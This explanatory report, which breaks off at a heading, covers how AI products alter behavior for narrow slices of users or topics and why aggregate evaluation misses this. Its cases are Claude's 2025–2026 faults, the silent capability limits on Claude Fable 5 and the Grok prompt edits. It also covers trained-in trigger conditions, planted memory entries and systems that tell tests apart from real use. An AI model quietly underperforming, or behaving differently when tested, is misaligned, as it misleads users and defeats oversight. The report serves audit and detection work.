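# Narrowly targeted behavior changes that aggregate evaluation of AI models misses

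## What a narrowly targeted change is and where it can be made

A narrowly targeted behavior change alters how an AI system responds to some requests but not others. The affected requests may come from certain people, accounts or regions, concern one topic, or arrive at certain hours. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on software that can make these distinctions for each message. Their developers routinely do this, often for ordinary reasons such as testing a new feature on a few users first.

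Narrowly targeted changes are hard to notice because people judge AI systems largely by aggregate evaluation, meaning averages over a broad test set or all traffic. These averages barely move when only a small group gets different answers. Such a change can come from an engineer's mistake, a deliberate company policy, or an unauthorized edit by an employee or an intruder.

### Slice, prevalence and within-slice effect

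The *slice* is the set of requests that a change affects. Its *prevalence* is the share of a total, such as all requests or all accounts, that falls inside the slice. One has to specify the total because these shares can differ widely. The *within-slice effect* is how much behavior changes for requests inside the slice.

A hypothetical assistant has one million accounts that send ten million requests a day. A rule singles out one law firm, whose 200 accounts send 20,000 of those requests, so the prevalence is 0.02 percent of accounts and 0.2 percent of requests. If the assistant used to decline 5 percent of everyone's requests and now declines 40 percent of the firm's, the within-slice effect is 35 percentage points. The overall refusal rate changes by that effect multiplied by the prevalence among requests, so it rises by only 0.07 points, from 5 percent to 5.07 percent. The firm's lawyers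 would probably complain within a morning, even though the operator's dashboard would look normal.

The size of the effect also depends on the metric. If the rule had made the assistant favor one supplier's products when advising the firm, the refusal rate would not have changed, even within the slice.

Existing products provide an example of each basis of selection. ChatGPT adds protections for users whom it predicts to be under 18. GrowthBook's *Feature Flag Rules*, a manual for software that switches product features on and off, lists overriding a setting for a single account that reported a bug among the common uses. Anthropic selects by topic when it hands certain virology questions from its model Opus 5.5 to the less capable Opus 5. The start date of ChatGPT's age prediction depended on region. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, reported a later start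 in the European Union because of requirements there. GrowthBook's customers can select by time, scheduling any rule to switch on or off at a set date and hour.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a nurse asks a chat assistant about a drug dose. Her message passes through several layers of software before she gets an answer, and the model is only one of them. These layers are similar across products, though their order varies. The model itself consists of its *weights*, the numbers set during training. Testing the weights alone means running the model on a set of questions without the rest of the product.

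The software first looks up the nurse's account, including her subscription plan, her employer's organization, her location and perhaps an age category. Some of this is inferred. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company may estimate age from the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use the product and how long the account has existed. OpenAI also applies temporary safety checks to whole accounts, so recent activity in Codex, its coding tool, may affect requests in ChatGPT. If a rule mislabeled the nurse at this stage, the error would affect every later step that reads the label. A test of the model's weights would show none of this because it involves no account.

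A narrowly targeted change can also be made with a *feature flag*, a switch that turns a setting on for chosen users or a chosen share of traffic without a new software release. *Targeting rules*, which are conditions in the serving software, determine which requests get the different setting. In GrowthBook's system, the rules form an ordered list. The first matching rule applies, and anyone who matches no rule gets the default. One rule at the top of the list can therefore change the product for a single account while the rules below it still apply to every other account.

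The same tools now cover AI settings. LaunchDarkly, another seller of flag software, explains in *Config targeting* how to serve different variations of a model's configuration to named individuals, to saved lists of people, or to anyone whose recorded attributes fit a condition, such as a region in Canada. An account with no recorded region matches neither "region is one of Canada" nor "region is not one of Canada", so an auditor who used one to check for regional differences could miss both kinds of rule.

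Percentage rollouts have a similar problem. The software samples randomly by an attribute, so everyone who shares a value of that attribute gets the same version. If the attribute is the company, the nurse's whole hospital gets one version, and she would not find a difference by comparing responses with her colleagues. GrowthBook's software logs each user's assignment in an experiment, but the manual lists no such tracking for plain targeting rules. Testing the model's weights would not detect changes made through the flags.

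The system then chooses a model version and a server. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that picked between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and what the user explicitly asked for. Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the models handled further requests. A targeting rule at this step could send the nurse's question to a weaker or older model under the same product name.

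A model's behavior can also depend on the hardware that serves it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company runs Claude on three kinds of chip and sells it through its own interface and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Anthropic holds these versions to what it calls strict equivalence standards, but during the serving faults of 2025 some users kept reaching a faulty server while others saw nothing wrong. This happened because its routing is "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tend to return to the server that took the first one. Testing one copy of the weights does not reveal a swap to another model or a fault on one group of machines.

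The next place to make a change is the *system prompt*, the instructions that the operator (the company running the product) places before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. A targeting rule could add one sentence for hospital accounts, such as an instruction to avoid dosage figures. LaunchDarkly's software can also insert recorded attributes into the prompt, so two people under the same rule can get different instructions. A tester who ran the weights with the standard system prompt would get results closer to those of the real product, but only for the version that the default rule serves.

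The system may then add text to the model's input from a *memory store*, which holds information about the user saved for later conversations. In ChatGPT, this can include past chats, files and connected email, depending on the user's plan and region, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT may list sources under an answer, with the caveat that they "may not show every factor that shaped a response". Claude keeps its memories as separate topics that users can read and edit, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. For organizations, Anthropic logs when an owner switches memory on or off, but not when a member edits an entry.

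With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, companies that build products on Claude can hold the memory store themselves, as files or in a database. Anyone who can write to that storage could plant a line in the nurse's record and in nobody else's. Researchers have measured how much remembered details shift a model's answers. A test of the weights starts with an empty memory, so it would miss the planted line, but it could show how the model reacts to such a line if the tester knew what to insert.

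The assembled text then reaches the model's weights. Training can build in a behavior that appears only when the input meets an *activation condition*, such as containing a particular phrase, subject or date. Researchers have planted such behaviors to find out whether auditors can discover them. A test of the weights covers changes made here, but it reveals the behavior only if one of the test questions meets the condition.

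An output filter checks the draft answer before the nurse sees it. Anthropic uses classifiers, which it describes as smaller automated AI systems, to detect risky requests and harmful outputs. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, these classifiers also review memory, files and search results, so two people who type the same sentence may get answers from different models because of something in their files. A targeting rule could make the filter stricter or looser for one group without changing the model's weights.

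Monitoring can also miss the filter's refusals. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers who use Claude through its programming interface receive a classifier refusal as a normal response with a special label, not as an error. A monitor that counted only errors would overlook a burst of refusals in one slice. Behavior also differs between routes to the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks*, a manual page for its testing tool Inspect, notes that the automatic retry on a second Claude model works only through Anthropic's own interface, not through the Amazon, Google or Microsoft clouds. Inspect records which model produced each answer.

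The *applied configuration* is the full set of model version, prompts, flags, memory and filters used for one request. The nurse and a colleague at another hospital use the same system only to the extent that their applied configurations match.

### Configuration and weights

Most of the steps above are configuration outside the weights, so changing them leaves the model file identical. A company could publish an honest test report on that file while some of its customers received a system that behaves differently. If a behavior is trained in, the condition that triggers it is in every copy of the weights, wherever the copy is deployed, and may not appear in any flag or prompt.

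Configuration is also much quicker to change. LaunchDarkly advertises that customers can change a model or prompt at any time without redeploying the application. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company pushed new system prompts late on a Sunday night in April 2025 after finding that an update had made GPT-4o too eager to please. The full return to the older model began on Monday and took about 24 hours. Because configuration can change this quickly, a targeted setting could appear on a Friday evening and be removed by Monday, between two scheduled tests of the product.

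Building a behavior into a model's weights requires access to the training process, suitable training data and the release of a new model, while adding a targeting rule requires only an account with the right permission. LaunchDarkly's customers can require a second person to approve targeting changes, but they have to turn this setting on.

The two kinds of change can work together. An activation condition may depend on text that the configuration supplies, such as a date in the system prompt or an employer's name in memory, and then neither part looks odd when tested separately. Some techniques fall between the two kinds. For example, serving software can load a small set of extra weights for selected requests and leave the main file unchanged. Because a targeting rule in the software selects those requests, an investigator would look for the cause in the configuration.

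### Ordinary uses, authorization and disclosure

These mechanisms all have legitimate uses. Gradual release limits the damage when a new version has a fault. GrowthBook's manual gives the example of a feature that goes to 1 percent of users, then 5, then 25, then everyone. In an A/B test, a company gives two random groups different versions and compares the results. Software has to treat people differently to protect minors and comply with local law, and personalization through memory does so by design. OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) credits Statsig's software for flags and A/B tests with "a central role in how we ship and learn quickly".

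A targeted change is troubling when nobody with the authority to approve it did so, or when the people affected were not told. A case from June 2026 had the second problem without the first. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard against requests about developing frontier language models. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the system card, the technical document published with a model, stated that Claude would "limit effectiveness" on such requests without notifying the user. The company had authorized the change and described it publicly, but a researcher who received a weakened answer had no way to tell.

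Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic at first defended the restriction as a way to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". Anthropic then apologized and made the safeguard visible. Opus 5.5 now has similar classifiers that still select requests by the same topic, but users of the Claude apps see a notice when one of them moves their request to another model. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

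Disclosure can also lag behind the change. In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI told developers that it might reroute requests resembling risky security work from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the older GPT-5.2. At that point, only an alpha version of one program displayed a message when this happened, and the other programs were due to follow within days. Until then, someone who had not read the documentation could easily have mistaken a weaker answer for ordinary variation in GPT-5.3-Codex's output.

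### What developers check before and after a release

OpenAI and Anthropic have each described their usual checks while explaining why a problem got past them. Before a release, OpenAI runs the candidate model on test sets for mathematics, coding and chat, and runs safety evaluations that can block the launch. Its own experts also talk with the model. For the most advanced models and for risky new products, internal and external testers try to provoke harmful behavior (red teaming). OpenAI then gives the candidate to a small number of users in an A/B test and judges the results by aggregate metrics such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

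Anthropic lists similar checks: benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers, and release to a small "canary" group before everyone else. The canary release gives early warning of faults that affect users at random, but it doesn't reveal a change that targets only accounts outside the group.

After a release, companies watch live metrics and complaints. Flag software can automate part of this by comparing users on the new version with users on the old one and raising an alarm when a chosen measure worsens. GrowthBook lists error rate, latency and conversions (how many users buy or sign up) as typical measures. OpenAI's April 2025 update reached all users of the model. It had passed its test sets and its A/B test, although some of the expert testers felt that the behavior was slightly off. After faults of its own, Anthropic committed to running quality evaluations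 continuously on the systems that serve customers. Such evaluations can catch a broken server or a misrouted request. They would catch a rule aimed at particular customers only if the evaluation requests carried the account details, memory and location that the rule depends on.

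## Incidents in which only some users or topics were affected

Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously after a series of accidental faults in the summer of 2025 gave some users worse answers. Nobody chose which users the faults would affect. Other narrow changes have come from company policy, employees acting alone and, in one case, the way a model had learned to search for information.

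### Claude's serving faults in 2025

On August 5, 2025, Anthropic's routing software began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Engineers had configured these servers for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens (pieces of words) at once, and short requests got worse answers there. At first the error affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across machines, sent more short requests to the same servers. The share of requests affected peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31.

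The share of users affected was even larger. Anthropic reports that about 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, its coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Coding sessions consist of many requests, so a small risk per request adds up. If each request had carried an independent 0.8 percent risk, a user who sent 45 requests would have had a 30 percent chance of being affected.

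Sticky routing concentrated the harm on some users, who could get poor answers for a whole session, so the risks were not independent.

Customers who used Claude through other companies' cloud platforms encountered the fault far less often. On Amazon Bedrock, misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On Google Cloud's Vertex AI, it stayed below 0.0004 percent of requests, so a tester who used only that service would have needed to send more than 250,000 requests, on average, to encounter the fault once.

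Updates on August 25 and 26 introduced two more bugs. One made some servers produce characters that did not belong, so the answer to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days and Sonnet 4 for nine, and it did not affect the Amazon or Google services.

The other bug was in the compiler, the program that translates the model's code for Google's chips. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and choosing among the most likely ones. A shortcut for finding those tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work once and then fail, and the outcome could change when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the bug in its small model Haiku 3.5 and suspected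 it in two others, but could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4.

Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. According to the company, the early reports looked like the usual variation in user feedback. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes the task. The evaluation results were also noisy. Each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the combined effect looked like random degradation. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase with the load-balancing change.

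Privacy controls that most users would want to keep also slowed the diagnosis. They limit how and when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that nobody has reported as feedback, so engineers could not examine many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs.

Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and finished rolling out the fix on its own platform and Google's on September 16, and on Amazon's on September 18. The company also developed evaluations that more reliably tell a working server from a broken one, added a check for unexpected characters before each release, and replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation. It planned better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy, and asked users to keep reporting problems. All the figures come from Anthropic, and outsiders could not check them or the company's assurance that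 it never lowers quality because of demand or the time of day.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

A similar episode followed seven months later, in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The model weights did not change, and developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API saw no difference.

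On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking had made the program look frozen. Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts. The change was not narrow, since the new default applied to anyone who did not change it. Anthropic says a dialog in the product explained the reasons, although *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) later described the company as "quietly rolling out" changes to the tool. Users said Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on April 7.

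A much narrower caching bug, introduced on March 26, affected only sessions that users resumed after more than an hour. Engineers wanted to reduce costs for these users by clearing the model's old reasoning once, when they returned. The software instead cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session, so the assistant repeatedly lost its reasons for earlier code edits. The bug lasted until April 10. A benchmark that starts a new session for each task would not have triggered it.

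The last change, made on April 16, was a line in the system prompt that instructed the model to keep text between its actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt and used a broader set of evaluations to measure the effect of each one. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

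Anthropic explains that each change "affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule", so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. The company's own use of Claude Code did not reproduce the problems at first. Many employees used a build meant for testing new features. An internal experiment with message queues made the caching bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Even engineers who tested the public build missed it. The bug had already passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated tests. Finding its cause took more than a week.

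InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as reading or editing a file. She found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first toward editing it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Session logs like these can reveal a change in particular people's work that an average over all customers would dilute. But a comparison over time can also pick up changes in the work itself. InfoQ found that the symptoms she reported closely matched the three causes Anthropic identified, but noted that the company's account does not verify every claim she made.

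Reddit users also said that Claude Code handed subtasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than people expected, and that this was visible only in the detailed logs. Anthropic's account doesn't mention this possibility. One commenter pointed out that a person at the keyboard can notice a weak answer and correct it, but in an automated pipeline the error may affect several more tasks before anyone sees it.

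Anthropic responded by moving more of its staff to the exact public build. It also committed to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to release changes gradually when they might reduce the model's intelligence. The company said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples had allowed it to find the faults.

### The silent limits on Claude Fable 5

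Unlike those faults, the June 2026 restriction on frontier model development in Claude Fable 5 was deliberate. Anthropic removed the original description of it from the system card two days after the release. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) and Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) include long excerpts from it.

According to the original card, the safeguard acted on requests for help with work such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. The card named three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. Steering vectors adjust the model's internal calculations while it runs. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often extra ones, and leaves the rest unchanged. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated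 in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations, a share far too small to show up in an average.

According to the card, this was the only category in which Fable 5's behavior changed without the user being told. For requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), Fable 5 handed the request to the older Opus 4.8 and told the user. Goldman's account of the silent category follows the card, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that a researcher building an AI would get a less capable model by default. The original card ruled this out by stating that Fable 5 would "not fall back to a different model". The difference affects detection because a log of which model answered can reveal a switch to Opus, but would still show Fable 5 if the operator had altered only the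 prompt or the internal calculations.

Customers who read only the launch post had no warning. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an essay by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes the post's promise that "Users will be informed whenever this occurs", which referred to the three visible categories. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* notes that the post did not mention the fourth category. The restriction became widely known because people read a paragraph in a 319-page document. The protests began within hours of the release on June 9 and did not depend on anyone having caught the model giving a weakened answer.

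A safeguard can affect an average score if it acts on enough of the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, a version that the company offers to selected partners with fewer restrictions. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding work in a command line, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent and Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent. In 20.9 percent of Fable 5's trials, a safety refusal moved the rest of the task to Opus 4.8, which could easily have affected the score. A safeguard that acted only on frontier model development would have had little chance of doing so unless the test included such work.

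Anthropic defended the silence in a statement that Willison reproduces. The company argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. It said an invisible safeguard could have a narrower target, which allowed a quick release with very few false positives (harmless requests restricted by mistake). *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains that some automated attacks on safety filters send many versions of a request and use each refusal to improve the next attempt. If the model instead does the task a little worse, the attacker has no clear signal to work with.

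According to the same essay, this probably doesn't fully explain the choice. If silence protects better against such attacks, Anthropic could have used it for cybersecurity too, where misuse seems more dangerous. A commenter under the essay argued that a Chinese laboratory would need only a few hours to learn to recognize the weakened answers. Another replied that someone who had never seen the full model do AI research would have nothing to compare them with. That second argument supports the safeguard, but an honest customer trying to find out whether the restriction applies to them would have the same problem.

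Some critics objected to the restriction itself, on grounds that would apply equally to an open refusal. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would increase its own power by continuing to use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others. Goldman also quotes Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, who feared that medical research would suffer wherever it depended on AI work.

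Lambert objected mainly that Anthropic had not disclosed the change. In his essay, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict cybersecurity and biology requests openly, and asked why it did not restrict AI research requests openly too. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned", and wrote that he could no longer trust it for his own work.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that users cannot report a safeguard's mistakes if they do not know it has acted. Reports of mistaken refusals had made Anthropic's earlier filters more precise. Users also would not notice if the company gradually widened the silent safeguards' scope. The author had spoken to friends in AI safety research who could not tell whether their projects would trigger the safeguards and were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all. The safeguards therefore affected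 trust well beyond the estimated 0.03 percent of traffic.

Anthropic announced the reversal on June 10, one day after the release, and said that requests would start visibly falling back to Opus 4.8 that week. According to the revised card, the API blocks flagged requests unless the developer opts in to automatic fallback.

Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false positives with the visible safeguards while the company refined its classifiers. One commenter on the essay about the silent safeguards reported a false positive in which Claude switched to Opus 4.8 while the commenter was checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper. The answers were good enough that the commenter would not have known about the switch without the notice.

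### Grok's instructions and searches in 2025

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, got it to show its system prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The instruction affected anyone whose question touched on that subject. Igor Babuschkin, then a senior engineer at xAI, said that an employee had added the line without asking for approval and that the company removed it after users pointed it out.

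Grok 3, the version involved, had been out for about a week. An answer that leaves out certain sources can look normal, especially to someone who does not know what the search would otherwise have found. People discovered the change because they could read the system prompt. xAI published no monitoring data showing how many answers the change had altered.

According to xAI, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone modified the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X, instructing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about baseball, television and other unrelated matters. Users noticed within hours and posted screenshots, and the replies stopped the same day.

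People discovered the change quickly in large part because it was so badly targeted. A line in a shared system prompt accompanies every request, and the model has to work out when it applies. Grok applied this one in conversations where nobody had mentioned South Africa, so any reader could see that something was wrong. If the instruction had taken effect only when people asked about South African politics, they would have received an opinionated answer on the subject they had asked about. Some would have objected, but they would have found it much harder to prove that anyone had tampered with the prompt.

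xAI said that the edit violated its policies and that the person responsible had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. The company did not name the person. It promised further checks on such edits and a team working around the clock to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts.

After xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users found that it sometimes searched X for Elon Musk's posts before answering a question about a controversial subject. No published prompt explained this behavior. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, asked Grok to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The record of its work that Grok displayed included a search for what Musk had written about the conflict.

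Willison found nothing in the system prompt that told Grok to look for Musk's opinion. He suspected that Grok did so when asked for its own opinion because it had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. When he replaced "who do you" with "who should one" in his question, the result was very different. This was an informal *paired test*, in which a tester asks the same question twice with one factor changed, so that any difference in the answers can be attributed to that factor.

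A few days later, xAI gave much the same explanation as Willison and changed the prompt to tell Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. The behavior did not require an employee to write a rule about Musk. It depended on both the topic and the wording, and users could identify it because the product displayed its searches. If the product had shown only the final answer, they would have had to infer the cause from a pattern in many answers.

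### Earlier cases at Uber, Volkswagen and X

Companies used software to treat selected people differently long before chat assistants existed. In March 2017, Mike Isaac of the *New York Times* reported on Greyball, a tool that Uber had used since about 2014 to avoid officials investigating its service in cities that restricted or banned it. Uber identified likely officials from signs such as where they opened the app and which employer their payment cards were linked to. It then showed them cars that did not exist, or no cars.

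An ordinary customer standing next to an inspector could still have gotten a ride, and Uber's overall statistics would have looked the same. Isaac learned of Greyball from current and former employees, who also provided documents. Uber said it used Greyball against people who broke its terms of service, including those who wanted to harm its drivers, but it soon banned using the tool against local regulators.

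Volkswagen's emissions software ran the pollution controls fully only during official laboratory tests, which it recognized from information such as speed and steering wheel position. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. The agency's September 2015 notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States from model years 2009 to 2015.

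Volkswagen's cars polluted more in almost all driving, but the official averages missed this for years because regulators measured only the few minutes in which the cars polluted less. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions using portable instruments on the road, in a study published in 2014. Regulators in California followed up, and Volkswagen admitted the deception more than a year later. An evaluation of an AI product has the same weakness if the serving software can distinguish test requests from ordinary ones.

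In February 2023, Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the newsletter *Platformer* that Twitter, now called X, had changed its feed-ranking system to favor Musk's posts. They wrote that Musk was angry that a post by President Biden about the Super Bowl had drawn more views than his own, and that engineers then multiplied the score of Musk's posts by 1,000. Many users opened the app the next day to find his posts filling their feeds. Musk called the article bogus. Whether or not the report was accurate, a much smaller multiplier would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary popularity of a very famous account.

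### Which cases become known

The public first learned of each of these problems from something other than a company's routine averages. Programmers complained about Claude in large numbers, and Grok's odd replies appeared in public threads. Employees exposed Greyball, and Anthropic itself had published the paragraph about Fable 5. Volkswagen's problem came to light because researchers chose to measure its cars outside the laboratory.

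The list is therefore biased toward changes that affected many people, produced strange results or left a readable trace. Claude Code's users are also unusually well placed to notice a fault, since they keep logs, know how software fails and compare experiences online. If an assistant gave slightly worse advice to the 200 accounts of a single law firm, the change would be harder to discover, and the lawyers might conclude that the product was mediocre.

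The sample also depends on how much companies disclose. Anthropic appears three times partly because it published two detailed accounts of its faults and described the Fable 5 restriction in writing. Users discovered two of the Grok cases because they could read Grok's prompt or its searches. A company that disclosed less could have had as many incidents, with fewer of them in this sample.

These incidents cannot be used to estimate how many cases remain undiscovered. The two deliberate schemes to mislead inspectors lasted for years, while most of the AI incidents ended within days or weeks. But the sample is too small and too skewed to show that skilled concealment is common. Complaints alone are also weak evidence. Some users will suspect a secret downgrade whenever they get a run of bad answers, and Anthropic's engineers could not at first distinguish the real faults of 2025 from these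 usual complaints.

| Case | Who or what it affected | Channel | Duration | What monitoring showed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude serving faults, 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour; two other bugs hit several models | Routing, server settings and a compiler | August 5 to mid-September | Evaluations did not capture the degradation | User complaints, then an internal investigation |
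| Claude Code changes, 2026 | Users on the default effort setting; sessions idle for over an hour; users under a new prompt | Product settings, caching and system prompt | March 4 to April 20, in overlapping periods | Initial tests did not reproduce the faults; a broader one later showed a 3% drop | User complaints and reproducible examples |
| Claude Fable 5 limits, 2026 | Requests about frontier model development; an estimated 0.03% of traffic | Methods such as altered prompts, steering or extra training | Days | Anthropic published only an advance estimate | Readers of the system card |
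| Grok, February 2025 | Answers about misinformation by Musk or Trump | System prompt | About a week at most in Grok 3 | No published data | Users read the prompt |
| Grok, May 2025 | Replies on X, including unrelated conversations | System prompt | Less than a day | xAI promised staff to catch what automated systems missed | Users saw off-topic replies |
| Grok, July 2025 | Some questions asking for its opinion on controversial subjects | Model behavior combined with a search tool | About a week | No published data | Users saw the searches |
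| Uber's Greyball | Suspected officials and others whom Uber flagged | Account rules in the app | About 2014 to 2017 | Officials saw a plausible but false app | Employees spoke to a reporter |
| Volkswagen | Cars on the road, outside official tests | Engine software | Model years 2009 to 2015 | Official tests showed clean results | Independent road measurements |
| X, 2023 (reported) | Posts by Musk in users' feeds | Ranking software | At least a day at full strength | No published data | Users' feeds and employees' accounts |

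## Why averages, usage statistics and random samples miss small groups

A change that affects 0.03 percent of traffic, Anthropic's estimate for its silent limits on Claude Fable 5, can make a product useless to the people it reaches without visibly moving any average. A random check of thousands of conversations can also miss the change, mostly because the sample would include few or no affected conversations.

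### How an average dilutes a change

Suppose an assistant completes 80 percent of the tasks people give it. A targeted change then cuts the success rate from 80 to 30 percent for 0.03 percent of requests and leaves the rest unchanged. The new average is 0.9997 × 80 + 0.0003 × 30, or 79.985 percent. The drop of 0.015 percentage points equals the share of requests affected (0.0003) multiplied by the drop in their success rate (50 points).

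The same calculation works for any slice. If *p* is the slice's prevalence, *a* the old success rate on all cases and *b* the new rate inside the slice, the average moves from *a* to (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*, a change of *p*(*b* − *a*). If the slice started at a different rate from the other cases, the average still changes by *p* times the change inside the slice.

Companies that run A/B tests routinely use this rule. *Zero to Hero* (2021), a paper on online experiments, describes measuring a feature's effect only on the users who triggered it, then multiplying that effect by the share of users who did. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) explains that including people who never encountered the feature dilutes the effect and adds noise. But this method requires a record of who triggered the feature, which an engineer looking for an unknown change doesn't have.

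Without that list, the tester has to compare overall averages from two sets of graded requests (arms), one from before the change and one from after. Testers usually accept a 5 percent significance level, which means one false alarm in 20 when nothing has changed. They also usually aim for 80 percent power, which means detecting a real change of the expected size four times in five. With these settings, the number of requests needed per arm is roughly

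*n* = 7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

where *a* and *b* are now the success rates in the two arms, written as fractions. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, uses an approximation of this kind. For the overall average, with rates of 0.80 and 0.79985, the formula gives about 110 million requests per arm. Inside the slice, with rates of 0.80 and 0.30, it gives 12. A correction for very small samples would raise the 12 to about 16.

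The gap is so wide because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the slice's share of requests, so a slice one tenth the size needs 100 times as many requests. For the same reason, a benchmark of 1,000 questions can reliably detect only a fall of at least about 5 points in the overall score. If the score on one slice fell by 50 points, that slice would have to make up about a tenth of the questions for the benchmark to detect it reliably.

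Grading 220 million conversations could be affordable. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic system that uses Claude to summarize conversations and group them by topic, at an estimated cost of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. At that price, the whole comparison would cost about $110,000. But the result would be hard to interpret because ordinary variation can easily move an average by more than 0.015 points.

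In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rises from around 35 percent of chat conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent on weekends. If the assistant's success rate were one percentage point lower on personal tasks than on other tasks, its average would be almost 0.15 points lower on weekends than on weekdays, a difference nearly ten times the effect of the targeted change.

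Asking both versions the same questions removes this kind of variation. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) explained why such paired comparisons are more powerful than comparing averages. If a model always gave the same answer to the same question, a single changed result would prove that the two versions differed, and about 20,000 pairs would give a 95 percent chance of finding one. But a real model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If one pair in ten disagreed by chance, the tester would need about 35 million pairs to detect the fall in the average.

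These estimates also assume that testers correctly calculate the standard error, the usual measure of how far chance moves an average. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. If the true standard error is twice the reported one, the test needs four times as many requests.

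### Finding a single affected request

A more modest use of a random sample is to find at least one affected request to examine. Each random request has a 0.9997 chance of falling outside the slice in the example, so the chance that *n* requests all miss it is 0.9997 to the power *n*, which drops to 5 percent when *n* reaches about 10,000. In general, the sample size needed for a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected request is about 3 divided by the slice's prevalence.

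By the statistical rule of three, a reviewer who reads 10,000 random conversations and finds no case of a problem can be 95 percent confident only that it affects fewer than about 0.03 percent of conversations. A service with ten million requests a day could still give up to about 3,000 bad answers daily, even if the reviewer overlooked none in the sample.

A random sample of 10,000 requests would include, on average, only about three from the slice, and about two of those would be failures. It would also include about 2,000 ordinary failures, because the assistant fails 20 percent of the time for everyone else.

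### Recognizing an affected request

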